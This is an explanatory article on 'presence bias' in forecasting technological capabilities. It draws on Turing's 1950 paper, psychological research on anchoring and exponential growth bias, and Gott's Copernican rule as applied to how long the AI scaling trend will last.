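# Presence Bias in Forecasting What Technology Can Reach

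## What is presence bias?

Presence bias is the tendency to give today's state of technology special weight, without evidence, when judging what technology can reach and when. A forecaster with this bias treats the present as a privileged point in the technology's history, where progress is about to either stop or succeed. Using knowledge of the present is not itself a bias, since every forecast starts from some.

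Presence bias has two forms. In a premature-limit error, a forecaster places a technology's limit at or just above its present level when the limit lies well beyond it. In an imminent-arrival error, a forecaster places a breakthrough close to the date of the forecast when the evidence does not support so early a date. The errors lead to opposite conclusions, "never" and "very soon", but both substitute the arbitrary date of the forecast for evidence about the technology.

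The forecaster Theodore Modis made a mild version of the premature-limit error in 2005, when he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption figures and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. Use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising, according to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about long-term technological change. Modis was right that there was a ceiling, since a share of the population cannot pass 100 per cent, but he put it too low. He was also more cautious than many forecasters, saying at the time that his figure was notional and that later data could change the curve.

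The definition includes the words "without evidence" because some limits do lie just above the present level, and a forecaster with good grounds for saying so is not biased. Airspeed is an example. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay on growth curves, describes how the speed record climbed through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 km/h. A good engineer could have worked out that ramjets would reach their limit near that speed, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for whatever came next. Their forecast would have put the end of progress close to their own date, but it would have been based on knowledge of engines and budgets.

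### The name and its neighbours

"Presence bias" is a label, not an established term, for a pattern that people in several fields have described under other names. The phrase sometimes has a different meaning. In *Thoughts on presence bias*, for example, the blogger p0mf (2024) uses it for the discount factor in reinforcement learning, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a future reward counts compared with one available now.

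That usage is close to *present bias* in economics, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, which concerns what people want rather than what they expect. *Presentism* in history is the habit of interpreting the past in present-day terms, though Lynn Hunt, in a 2002 column for the American Historical Association, also used the word for the shift in historians' interest towards recent times. *Chronocentrism*, which the sociologist Jib Fowles coined in the journal *Futures* in 1974, is the belief that one's own times matter more than any other.

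Chronocentrism is the closest of these ideas to presence bias, and especially to the imminent-arrival error, because someone who thinks the present age is the most important one will easily assume that the great breakthrough will happen in it. But chronocentrism is much broader, since someone can be chronocentric about morals or music without having a view on a technology's limits.

Two terms from futures studies better fit the other side of the pattern. *We are all temporal chauvinists now* (Candy, 2007) discusses "temporal chauvinism", an unthinking attachment to one's own scale of time. Several people seem to have coined the phrase independently. Candy also discusses "the crackpot realism of the present", the political scientist Jim Dator's name for the understandable but misleading belief that today's world will dominate the future. Dator was writing about society at large. Applied to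 technology, this belief leads towards the premature-limit error, because someone who cannot take a different future seriously will tend to see today's machines as the final ones. Experiments give the general tendency some support. For instance, Givi (2018) found that people overestimate how likely the future is to resemble the present.

### Thresholds, limits and curves

We can only measure how wrong a forecast was if we know what it predicted. A *capability threshold* is a stated level of performance that a technology either has or has not reached, such as beating the best human player at chess. The mathematician Alan Turing carefully defined one in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He described an imitation game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have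 no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. That forecast includes a level, a test and an approximate date. He thought the looser question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to deserve discussion.

A *limit*, or ceiling, is a level that a technology cannot pass however long people work on it. A technology can have a limit and still cross the threshold that interests people, as long as the limit is higher than the threshold. Evidence that progress must eventually stop therefore does little to show that it will stop before that threshold.

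Two curves come up again and again in such arguments. An *exponential curve* is growth by a constant factor in each period:

x(t) = x₀ · gᵗ

where x₀ is the starting level, t the number of periods and g the factor. With g = 2 the quantity doubles each period, and the gain in any one period equals the whole level at the start of it. The gains themselves keep growing.

A *logistic curve*, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, has a ceiling L:

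x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets the steepness and m is the date of the *inflection point*. Long before m, the curve is almost exponential. At m, the level is half the ceiling and growth is fastest. After m, the yearly gains shrink and the level approaches L. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of total cases in an epidemic, which multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then grow more slowly as fewer people are left to infect.

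No physical process can grow forever, so every exponential trend must eventually bend. Astral Codex Ten accepts this but argues that the bend need not come "at the exact moment you're doing your analysis". While growth is still close to exponential, it is difficult to tell from the data alone where the ceiling is.

A limit may also apply to one technique rather than to the goal itself. Propellers reached their limit, and jet engines then raised the airspeed record further. The inventor Ray Kurzweil generalises from such cases. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but holds that each new one builds on those before it, so the "cascade" as a whole grows exponentially. Modis objects that the whole is also an S-curve, and that we are seeing it from somewhere near its middle. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take.

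Fisher and Severini treat this as a dispute about which model to use, and they criticize both men. A logistic curve suits a quantity with a built-in maximum, such as a percentage of the population. Nobody has shown that technology as a whole has such a maximum, so a forecaster who fits a logistic curve to it has assumed the point in dispute. Kurzweil's exponential curve needs independent support just as much.

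### One series, four dates

An invented example illustrates how much these assumptions matter. Suppose machines scored 10 on a test two years ago, 20 last year and 40 now, and the threshold of interest is 640. Four forecasters look at the same three scores.

| What the forecaster assumes | When the score reaches 640 |
|---|---|
| The score goes on doubling every year | In 4 years |
| The score goes on rising by 20 a year, the latest gain | In 30 years |
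| The score levels off at a ceiling of 80 | Never |
| "We are nearly there" | Next year |

If the score keeps doubling every year, it will go to 80, 160, 320 and then 640, which takes four years. If it rises by a steady 20 a year, the remaining 600 points will take 30 years. To reach 640 next year, it would have to rise sixteenfold, but it has only doubled in each of the past two years.

The forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 80 implicitly places the inflection point exactly at the present, because a logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling and the present score is 40. A logistic curve with that ceiling, drawn through the readings of 20 and 40, gives 8 for two years ago, when the true reading was 10. On a test with any noise, few people would notice the difference. The curve then gives 60, 72 and 77 for the next three years and never reaches 640. With a ceiling of 1,000, the curve gives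 9.9, 20 and 40 for the past three readings and passes 640 in a little over five years, about a year later than endless doubling would.

The three numbers are not enough to settle who is right. If a machine of this design can answer only 80 points' worth of the test's questions, "never" is correct for that design, and the forecaster who counted on doubling was careless. If a laboratory has a far better method ready for release, "next year" may be correct too. The forecaster who extends the doubling also needs a reason to assume that the growth factor will hold for four more years. The example does show the size of the disagreement, which runs from one year to never on identical data.

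It also gives a way to recognise presence bias. A biased forecast shifts as time passes because it is set relative to the forecaster's present. Suppose each forecaster had applied the same rule a year earlier, when the score was 20 and the latest gain was 10. Repeating that gain every year would have put the threshold 62 years away. The same rule now gives 30 years, and if the score doubles again it will give 14. A forecaster who always sets the ceiling at twice the current score would have set it at 40 last year, which the machines have now reached, and after another doubling would set it at 160 next year. Somebody who says "next year" every year also keeps moving the forecast.

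Something similar has happened with solar power. Astral Codex Ten describes a series of forecasts in which forecasters expected each year that installation was about to level out, but it kept growing. Repeated revisions in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than a single revision, which may just be a reasonable response to new data.

### Turing on machines that "will never do X"

Turing gave an early diagnosis of the premature-limit error in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He was answering critics who granted that machines could do everything he had mentioned but added, "you will never be able to make one to do X". The examples of X he listed include being kind, having a sense of humour, learning from experience, falling in love and doing something really new. The critics usually offered no support for these claims, and Turing suspected that most of the claims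 rested on scientific induction, reasoning from observed cases to a general rule.

Turing described the reasoning of a man who has seen thousands of machines. They are ugly, each serves a very limited purpose and is useless for even a slightly different one, and no single machine shows much variety in what it does. "Naturally he concludes that these are necessary properties of machines in general." Turing thought that people mostly reasoned this way unconsciously. He added that a few years earlier, when hardly anybody had heard of digital computers, people often didn't believe a description of what they could do unless it also explained how they were built. Their generalization from familiar machines was wrong about machines that engineers could already build.

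The thousands of machines in the sample all came from one period and were alike in a respect that engineers could change, so they were weak evidence about what later machines could do. Turing connected many of their shortcomings with very small storage capacity. Until shortly before he wrote, a store of even a thousand digits was very rare. The computer at Manchester held about 165,000 binary digits, and he thought the imitation game would need about a thousand million, roughly 6,000 times as many. An observer could learn nothing about machines with large stores by looking at more machines with small ones. Turing compared generalizing from these machines to the mistake of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

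A claim that no machine will ever do X covers every machine that anybody could build, so it needs an argument that applies to all of them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues against an early date for transformative AI, but it grants that proving a technology will not happen requires ruling out every possible configuration of it, including those nobody has yet imagined. It adds that the same argument applies in reverse. Forecasters can fail to foresee obstacles as well as routes around them, and a person who predicts an early breakthrough from a run of recent successes is also relying on a narrow sample.

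The critics' induction was fair, however, as a judgement about the machines of the day. Turing made this distinction when he discussed Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". The physicist Douglas Hartree had remarked in 1949 that her statement did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself", but that the machines built or planned in her time did not seem to have this property. Turing agreed entirely, noting that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to believe that they had it.

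Turing also argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could imitate any other digital computer. If some digital computer could originate things, so could an Analytical Engine with those resources. Lovelace's observation could therefore be accurate about the engine Babbage planned without showing what its design allowed. This argument doesn't show that machines would pass the imitation game, or do so within fifty years, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

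## Why do people give the present too much weight?

Turing thought his critics were wrong because they had an unrepresentative sample, having only seen machines with very little memory. But people also give the present too much weight when they have better evidence. Psychologists have found several habits of mind that could explain this, mostly by asking people about the weather, their own personalities or money in a bank. Whether the same habits distort forecasts about technology is a separate question.

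### Anchoring on current conditions

*Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to stay close to whatever a person considered first. Givi and Galak (2019), in *The 'Future Is Now' Bias*, ran nine studies with over 3,800 participants and found that people tend to expect the future to resemble the present, even when they know the exact probabilities. They argue that people form a first impression from present circumstances and then adjust it too little once they learn the odds.

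In one study, reported by Advisor.ca, a trade publication for financial advisers, participants read about an imaginary cold front approaching the African coast. They were told there was a 50 per cent chance that the wind would hold, keeping the front on Path A, and a 50 per cent chance that it would change, sending the front along Path B. Seventy-nine per cent said Path A. In another study, a coin flip was about to decide a board game, so the score was irrelevant, but more than 70 per cent still picked the player who was ahead.

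The 79 per cent figure is 29 percentage points above an even split, but it probably overstates the error, because a person who must choose between two equally likely answers loses nothing by choosing the familiar one. Many of the 79 per cent were strongly confident in their choice, which is more telling.

Some of the studies were also incentive-compatible, meaning that participants did best by giving their honest best guess. *The "Future Is Now" Heuristic*, a 2018 poster by Givi and Galak, describes two weather studies of this kind. All participants saw tomorrow's forecast, but only some also saw today's weather. In the first study, the forecast gave two kinds of weather a 38 per cent chance each and a third kind 24 per cent. In the second, the chances were 37, 39 and 24 per cent, so there was a single best answer. In both studies, people who knew today's weather leaned towards predicting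 the same for tomorrow. In the second, though, choosing the 37 per cent outcome over the 39 per cent one lowered the chance of being right by only two percentage points.

Another study varied the order of the information. People favoured the present only when they learned about it before hearing the probabilities. The poster attributes this to "recency in belief formation", but the later paper's anchoring explanation seems to fit better, since the earlier information had the lasting effect.

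Technology forecasters usually learn the facts in that same order, knowing what today's machines can do long before they look at a trend or a base rate. But unlike the board-game score, which had no bearing on the coin, today's technology is real evidence about next year's. Forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, so it is much harder to say when they are giving the present too much weight.

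"The present" can also mean either the current level of something or the direction it is moving. Most people expected the moving cold front to stay on course. A forecaster who thinks this way about a test score that has doubled every year will expect it to keep doubling, while one who anchors on the current score will expect it to stay about the same. The experiments suggest that people expect the present to persist, but they don't show which feature of a technology people will expect to continue.

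### The end-of-history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked participants how much they had changed in the past ten years, how much they expected to change in the next ten, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little.

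This result compares predictions with memories. In the main design, as Jarrett (2013) describes it in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, one group recalled their personalities of ten years earlier and another predicted theirs ten years ahead. If the first group exaggerated how much they had changed, the same gap would appear even if the second group had predicted perfectly. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore looked at 3,808 people from an older survey who had filled in personality questionnaires about ten years apart. Live Science's *You May Not Recognize Yourself in 10 Years* reports that their measured change was nearly identical to the change that people in the new study remembered. But Jarrett points out that the comparison was indirect, because the older survey used a different measure of personality.

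Jarrett also raises the problem that people may not know in which direction they will change. Suppose a woman scores 5 for extraversion and is equally likely to score 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 5, which counts as no change, although she is certain to change by two points. A population of such people would appear to have the illusion even though each had predicted as well as possible. Quoidbach and colleagues partly answered this by asking over a thousand people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The gap between reported and predicted change remained, but this comparison still relied on memory.

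Later researchers followed the same people over time and disagreed about what they found. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used a survey in which 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 three times, roughly nine years apart. About 38 per cent correctly predicted how much their rating would change, 36 per cent expected too little change and 26 per cent too much. Because only a minority had expected too little change, Harris and Busseri concluded that the illusion did not describe how most people saw their life satisfaction.

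In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) reached the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They argued that a stable average can hide large individual changes, because rises and falls cancel out. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) ran a similar analysis on their own sample. Regardless of direction, people had predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. But when Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people had expected more improvement than they experienced.

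The same people can underestimate how much they will change and overestimate how much they will improve. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, participants underestimated the size of their changes by 0.72 standard deviations and overestimated their improvement by 0.22. On one personality measure, scored out of 100, the students who declined had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points but fell by about 12. Those who improved had predicted a rise of about 8 points and rose by 13.

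These follow-ups avoid the problem of faulty memory, but not the problem of the woman who scores 5. People who are unsure which way they will change tend to predict less change than occurs. Random variation in people's answers also adds to the measured change. In the study by Molouki and colleagues, the only measure that did not fit the general pattern was a ten-item personality test, which gave more consistent results on retesting than the five-item version. This single exception is weak evidence that random variation explains part of the gap between predicted and measured change.

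All of this research is about how people see themselves. Jarrett asked whether people would make the same mistake about human culture in general, but none of these studies tested that. The technology case is simpler in one respect. A personality can shift either way, so "no change" may be a sensible middle guess. But the best performance any machine has achieved on a task can only stay the same or rise, so someone who predicts no change can't defend the forecast as a compromise between a rise and a fall.

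### Underestimating compound growth

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate how fast an exponential curve rises. If someone expects roughly equal gains in each period, their estimates will fall further below the true figure over time. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated the bias in 1975 with forecasts of pollution, and found it whether people saw the figures in tables or graphs. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation on how people judge AI, describes this work and adds new experiments.

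In one study, 455 people imagined putting $1 in a bank at a fixed yearly return and guessed, without a calculator or paper, how much they would have after 20 and 40 years. At 10 per cent a year, 61 per cent of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79 per cent guessed too low for year 40. At 50 per cent a year, everyone guessed too low for year 40. The correct answer was about $11 million, and the reported errors imply that half the participants guessed roughly $135 or less.

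Meikle concluded that people become less accurate as growth rates rise and periods lengthen. Part of that is automatic, because he measured errors in dollars and the correct answers became enormous. The share of people who guessed too low is a fairer measure, and it also rose, until it included nearly everyone. Anyone can get large numbers wrong. The University of Kansas article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* quotes Meikle as saying that a penny doubled 64 times becomes more than 184 billion dollars. The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

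Meikle also applied the idea to AI. In September 2017, he asked 213 Americans when computers or robots would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. He considered four of the tasks clearly within their abilities already.

| Task | Year done, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
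| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

More than half of the participants placed each achievement in the future. Those who answered "never" set a limit below what machines had already done. But these answers may have nothing to do with compounding. Someone who hadn't read about a poker tournament held earlier that year would give the same answer, and so would someone who took "identify types of cancer" to mean routine use in hospitals rather than a demonstration.

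In a second study, Meikle expected lay people to predict later dates for AI milestones than experts had, but they predicted earlier ones. Their median date for an even chance of a machine that could do most human professions was 2040, compared with 2045 in an earlier survey of experts. For an even chance of a machine passing an hour-long version of Turing's test, lay people said 2030 and experts had said 2040. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered several years earlier and may have had the bias too. Still, it doesn't support the idea that poor intuitions about compounding make the public's AI dates too late.

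Forecasters can also avoid the bias by doing the calculation. Meikle gives the example of the Human Genome Project. In 1990, biochemists gave themselves 15 years to finish, although they had covered only one ten-thousandth of the genome in the previous year. They had correctly allowed for exponential growth in computing speed, and they finished in 13 years. So the bias is more likely to affect casual judgements than calculated forecasts.

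Some AI researchers believe that such casual judgements shape public debate. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser of the AI company Anthropic compared talk of an AI slowdown with the early response to COVID-19, when many commentators failed to extrapolate the growth in cases (PPC Land, *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). The comparison is a fair illustration of the bias, but we cannot infer how long an exponential trend will last from the fact that people underestimate it.

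### Ignorance read as difficulty

The writer Luke Muehlhauser noticed a pattern in conversations with scientists. They would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that some difficult technology was more than 50 years away. In his 2012 essay *Overconfident Pessimism*, he argues that these two claims are inconsistent. Someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should give a wide range of dates, both early and late, because firmly ruling out the early ones requires knowing quite a lot.

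If a forecaster is 90 per cent sure that a technology is more than 50 years away, and the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, that yearly chance must be about 0.2 per cent, or one in 475. If it were 2 per cent, which is also small, the technology would have roughly a 64 per cent chance of arriving within the 50 years. To be so confident, the forecaster has to be able to tell a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

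Muehlhauser suggests that people make such forecasts because they treat "I can't see how to do this" as a fact about the problem. In 1901 Wilbur Wright expected human flight to take another fifty years, and Muehlhauser thinks this was because Wright was absorbed in the difficulties and took his own lack of a solution as evidence that one was far off. Muehlhauser also suspects a double standard, in which "AI will not come soon" feels like proper scientific doubt although it can be as bold a prediction as "AI will come soon". One commenter attributed this to reputation, saying that scientists look like mere enthusiasts if they wrongly predict a breakthrough but suffer no similar harm if they wrongly rule one out.

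Another commenter asked how Muehlhauser could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that had come true. People remember failed dismissals and collect them in lists, but nobody keeps a list of the inventions that experts correctly said were a long way off. Muehlhauser accepted the point and revised the essay to say only that the scientists he had spoken to might be overconfident, since he did not know how their other predictions had turned out. He kept the charge of inconsistency, which doesn't depend on a track record.

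A forecaster can reply even to that charge. Most proposed inventions do not arrive in any given half-century, so a forecaster who knows nothing special about a technology may still give it a low probability. This judgement relies on a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The reply works only if the forecaster has such a set in mind and has counted the cases, and the scientists in Muehlhauser's account offered no count.

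Another commenter observed that some pessimism is well founded. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, and engineers understand propulsion well enough to rule out practical travel near the speed of light any time soon. In such cases the forecaster can identify the obstacle, which is different from not knowing how to proceed.

This is the proposed cause most directly about technology, but it has the least systematic evidence. Muehlhauser offers anecdotes and a few quotations. He also cites research showing that the ranges people give are generally too narrow. When people are 80 per cent sure that a range contains the right answer, it does so only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. This supports the view that forecasters claim too much precision, but it doesn't show that they lean towards late dates.

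### Clarke's failures of nerve and imagination

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke sorted mistaken dismissals of new technology into two kinds in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a *failure of nerve*, forecasters have all the relevant facts but will not accept the conclusion. In a *failure of imagination*, forecasters reason correctly from what is known but do not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

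Clarke's categories of error help to separate the psychological causes, although he did not intend them as explanations. The man in Turing's example, who has only seen machines built for one narrow purpose, shows a failure of imagination. So does an expert propeller engineer who takes the top speed of propellers to be the limit for aircraft. According to Jarrett, Quoidbach and colleagues suggested that people find it hard to imagine how they will change and conclude from this that change is unlikely. The same mechanism could explain such failures of imagination.

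Meikle ran an experiment that comes quite close to Clarke's description of failure of nerve. He asked 802 people how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the other way round, and how fast computers were improving each year. He then showed them what their two answers implied for 50 years later. If someone had said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50 per cent a year, those answers implied that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

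People were less willing to accept the result when it concerned humans. Agreement averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among those who had chosen a growth rate of at least 50 per cent, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle attributes the difference to *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach the conclusions one prefers. Meikle and Bonner make the same argument in a later paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting*. But both groups' averages were slightly above the middle of the scale, so people did not on the whole reject what their own figures implied. The two groups may also have chosen different starting figures, in which case they were judging different claims.

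Another experiment, with 639 people, supports the same conclusion. Participants agreed less with predictions about what machines would do by 2060 when the predictions mentioned bad consequences, such as mass unemployment. Their average agreement was 3.66, compared with 4.16 when the same predictions mentioned no consequences. Some participants may have doubted that unemployment would follow, whatever they thought about the machines.

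### Which error each cause produces

Most of these causes lead towards the premature-limit error. Anchoring on the current level does so directly, and the end-of-history illusion would too if people applied it to machines. In both of Clarke's failures, the forecaster dismisses a technology, either because they cannot see a way past the present method or because they will not accept what the figures imply. Forecasters who treat ignorance as difficulty usually predict a distant date, or "never" if they cannot imagine any solution.

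Exponential growth bias differs slightly in that it leads people to predict a date that is much too late, like the 30 years in the earlier test score example, rather than "never". Only someone who isn't planning that far ahead would take such a forecast as a claim about a limit.

The imminent-arrival error needs other explanations, and the best candidate is again a form of anchoring. LeBoeuf and Shafir, in *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments* (2009), compared questions such as "How many days until...?" with ones such as "On what date...?" People gave consistently nearer estimates when they counted in units from the present. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that people count forward from now and stop too soon. In line with this, people gave higher estimates when they counted in larger units, and a warning about stopping too soon reduced the effect.

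Nobody can directly observe people adjusting from an anchor, and psychologists still argue about this explanation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor. But the effect of the wording does not depend on that explanation. If the effect extends to technology, people asked "How many years until machines can do this?" will give earlier answers than people asked "In what year?" This might contribute to forecasters' often-reported tendency to place AI within their own lifetimes, if that tendency is real.

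Expecting recent momentum to continue can have the same result, especially after a run of quick successes. So can being unaware of an obstacle. One of Muehlhauser's commenters gave the example of the flying car. Inventors have built small aircraft that can also use roads, so anyone who treated this as an aircraft design problem could reasonably have expected flying cars soon. But a working transport system also needs safety, automation and suitable rules, and bad pilots can do far more damage than bad drivers.

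Meikle's results give little support to the idea that hope causes premature excitement. In the experiment about 2060, attaching good consequences to a prediction did not make people more likely to believe it. Their average agreement was 4.15 with good consequences attached and 4.16 with none. People who have invested money or a career in a technology may well be more hopeful than Meikle's participants, who were members of the public paid 30 cents to take part.

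## What follows if now is an ordinary moment?

A forecaster might try to correct for these habits of mind by adopting the *temporal Copernican principle*, the presumption that we do not live at an exceptional moment in history. It extends to time the idea, which began with Copernicus, that the Earth has no special place in the universe. The principle seems to be a good defence against both forms of presence bias, because anyone who accepts it needs a reason to predict that progress will end now or that a great breakthrough will happen now. But people have used it to argue both that a current trend will probably not stop soon and that a transformative breakthrough will probably not come soon, and these two conclusions can conflict.

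### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott came up with the argument on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969. The physicist Carlton Caves repeats Gott's account in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The Wall was eight years old. Gott had not timed his visit to fit any stage of its history, so he reasoned that he had a 50 per cent chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. If he was at the beginning of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and it would stand for another 24 years. If he was at the end, three quarters had passed and it would stand for another two years and eight months. He told a friend there was a 50 per cent chance that the Wall's remaining life lay between these figures. It came down 20 years later, within that range.

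Gott (1993) published a general version of the rule in the journal *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. Suppose that a process will last D years in total, and an observer comes across it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The share of its life that has already passed, T/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Its remaining life will be more than Y times its present age only if that share is below 1/(1 + Y), and the chance of that is also 1/(1 + Y). If t is the number of further years, then Y = t/T, and the rule becomes:

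P(the process lasts more than t further years) = T / (T + t)

If now is an ordinary moment in the life of a process of age T, the process has an even chance of lasting at least another T, so its median remaining life equals its present age. For a 95 per cent range, Gott left out the first and last fortieths of the process's life. The remaining life is 39 times the present age if one fortieth has passed, and one thirty-ninth of the present age if 39 fortieths have passed. It therefore lies between T/39 and 39T with 95 per cent probability. For our species, which Gott took to be 200,000 years old, the range is 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

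*Lindy's law*, a looser form of the same idea, is the rule that we should expect a process of unknown cause to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

### How long will the AI trend last?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applied Lindy's law to AI in his May 2026 essay on growth curves. He prefers forecasts based on an understanding of what drives a trend, and recommends the law only as a default for people who lack that understanding. His example is walking past a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago. Under Gott's rule, the chance that it erupts within the next hour is 60/70, or 86 per cent. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

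Most people say that AI's "scaling era", in which developers have improved models largely by using more computing power and data, began in 2019, so T = 7. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22 per cent, as Alexander says. The 95 per cent range runs from about two months to 273 years, and even the 50 per cent range runs from two years and four months to 21 years.

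Alexander expects the trend to continue for another seven years "on average", although he uses the word "median" for the geyser. Under Gott's rule, only the median can be seven years, because the mean is infinite. The mean is found by adding the chances that the trend lasts at least one more year, at least two more years, and so on: 7/8 + 7/9 + 7/10 + ... These terms shrink so slowly that the total grows without limit.

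A version of Lindy's law with a finite mean gives a different forecast. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might last, assumes that the mean remaining life is a fixed multiple of the present age. The probability density of a total life of D years must then fall in proportion to 1/D^α, with α greater than 2. Under Gott's rule α is exactly 2, so the mean is infinite. If the mean remaining life equals the present age T, α is 3, and the chance of lasting t more years becomes the square of T/(T + t). The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is then 40 per cent, instead of 22 per cent under Gott's rule, and its median remaining life is just under three years. Someone who took "on average" literally would therefore be much less confident that the trend will last.

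The rule can also forecast whether a trend will reach a capability threshold. If a goal needs three more years of a trend that has already lasted seven, the chance that the trend lasts long enough is 7/10. In the earlier test-score example, the score had doubled for two years and needed four more years of doubling to reach the threshold, so the chance would be 2/6, or one in three.

These are not quite the chances of reaching the threshold, because a trend that slowed after two years might still get there in five. Alexander is also forecasting when the trend will change shape, and that change could be an acceleration. The figure of 7/10 also depends on three more years of the trend being enough, which we cannot learn from Gott's rule.

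A forecast made this way changes as time passes. In 2020, when the trend was one year old, the rule gave it an even chance of ending by 2021 and only one chance in seven of lasting until 2026. By 2022 the even-odds date was 2025, and now it is 2033. Moving the date back repeatedly is justified here, because each further year of survival is evidence that the trend is long-lived. Someone who says every year that progress is about to stop ignores this evidence. In the forecasts of solar power, by contrast, repeated revision in one direction was a sign of bias.

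### Known ages and known causes

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, reports several tests of his rule. On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Forty had since closed, all within their 95 per cent ranges. *Cats*, for example, had run for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also checked the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. Of the 312 cases he could decide, the rule was right in 295, or 94.55 per cent.

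In *Predicting future duration from present age*, a follow-up to his earlier critique, Caves (2008) replies that this kind of success is trivial. In any large group of things chosen without regard to age, about half will be in the first half of their lives. But that doesn't mean a particular member whose age we know has an even chance of reaching twice that age.

Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. In 1999 he listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department, six of which were over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of the six an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of these dogs that it would not, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and none of the six lived that long. Gott answers that the oldest dogs in a sample are "special by definition" and that his rule is meant for a random dog. He expected it to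 succeed for at least 22 of the 24.

Both are right about the dogs, but Caves's point is the relevant one for AI. The scaling trend is a single process whose age we know, so a guarantee about large groups of processes of all ages doesn't help.

Caves shows that a forecaster who knows the age of something should start from what they already believed about how long such things last, then discard every total lifetime shorter than that age. This produces Gott's formula only if the forecaster originally believed that the probability of a total lifetime D falls in proportion to 1/D². Such a belief has no natural time scale, because its shape is the same whether D is measured in minutes or centuries. Caves concludes that Gott's formula is the best rule available when a forecaster cannot identify any time scale, and that it is unjustified otherwise.

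Gott defends a different derivation of the formula, based on a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town and sees a tram numbered 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 up and he knows nothing about the size of the town, there is a 50 per cent chance that the town has at least 200 trams. Caves objects to the equivalent argument about time because long-lived processes are more likely to be under way when someone looks, and this cancels the inference. Gott thinks this correction applies only when we have data on how long similar things last. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who knows nothing about durations, because both men allow such a person to use T/(T + t).

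People usually know something about how long a thing will last. In an example from Caves, a stranger learns that a woman is celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living beyond 100 and a one-in-three chance of living beyond 150. A 30-minute timer that has run for 20 minutes has ten left, but the rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will stop sooner.

Gott accepts that more information can narrow a forecast, and illustrates this with Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper came out. The rule gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The record of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295 days. Including constitutional term limits and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed the range to 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper came out, which was within all three ranges, though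 the last was much narrower than the others.

AI forecasters have some information about computing power, data and budgets. Astral Codex Ten reports that people who model these inputs expect scaling to continue at its present rate for another few years. A forecaster who has a sound model of this kind, or evidence of an approaching obstacle, should use it instead of Gott's rule.

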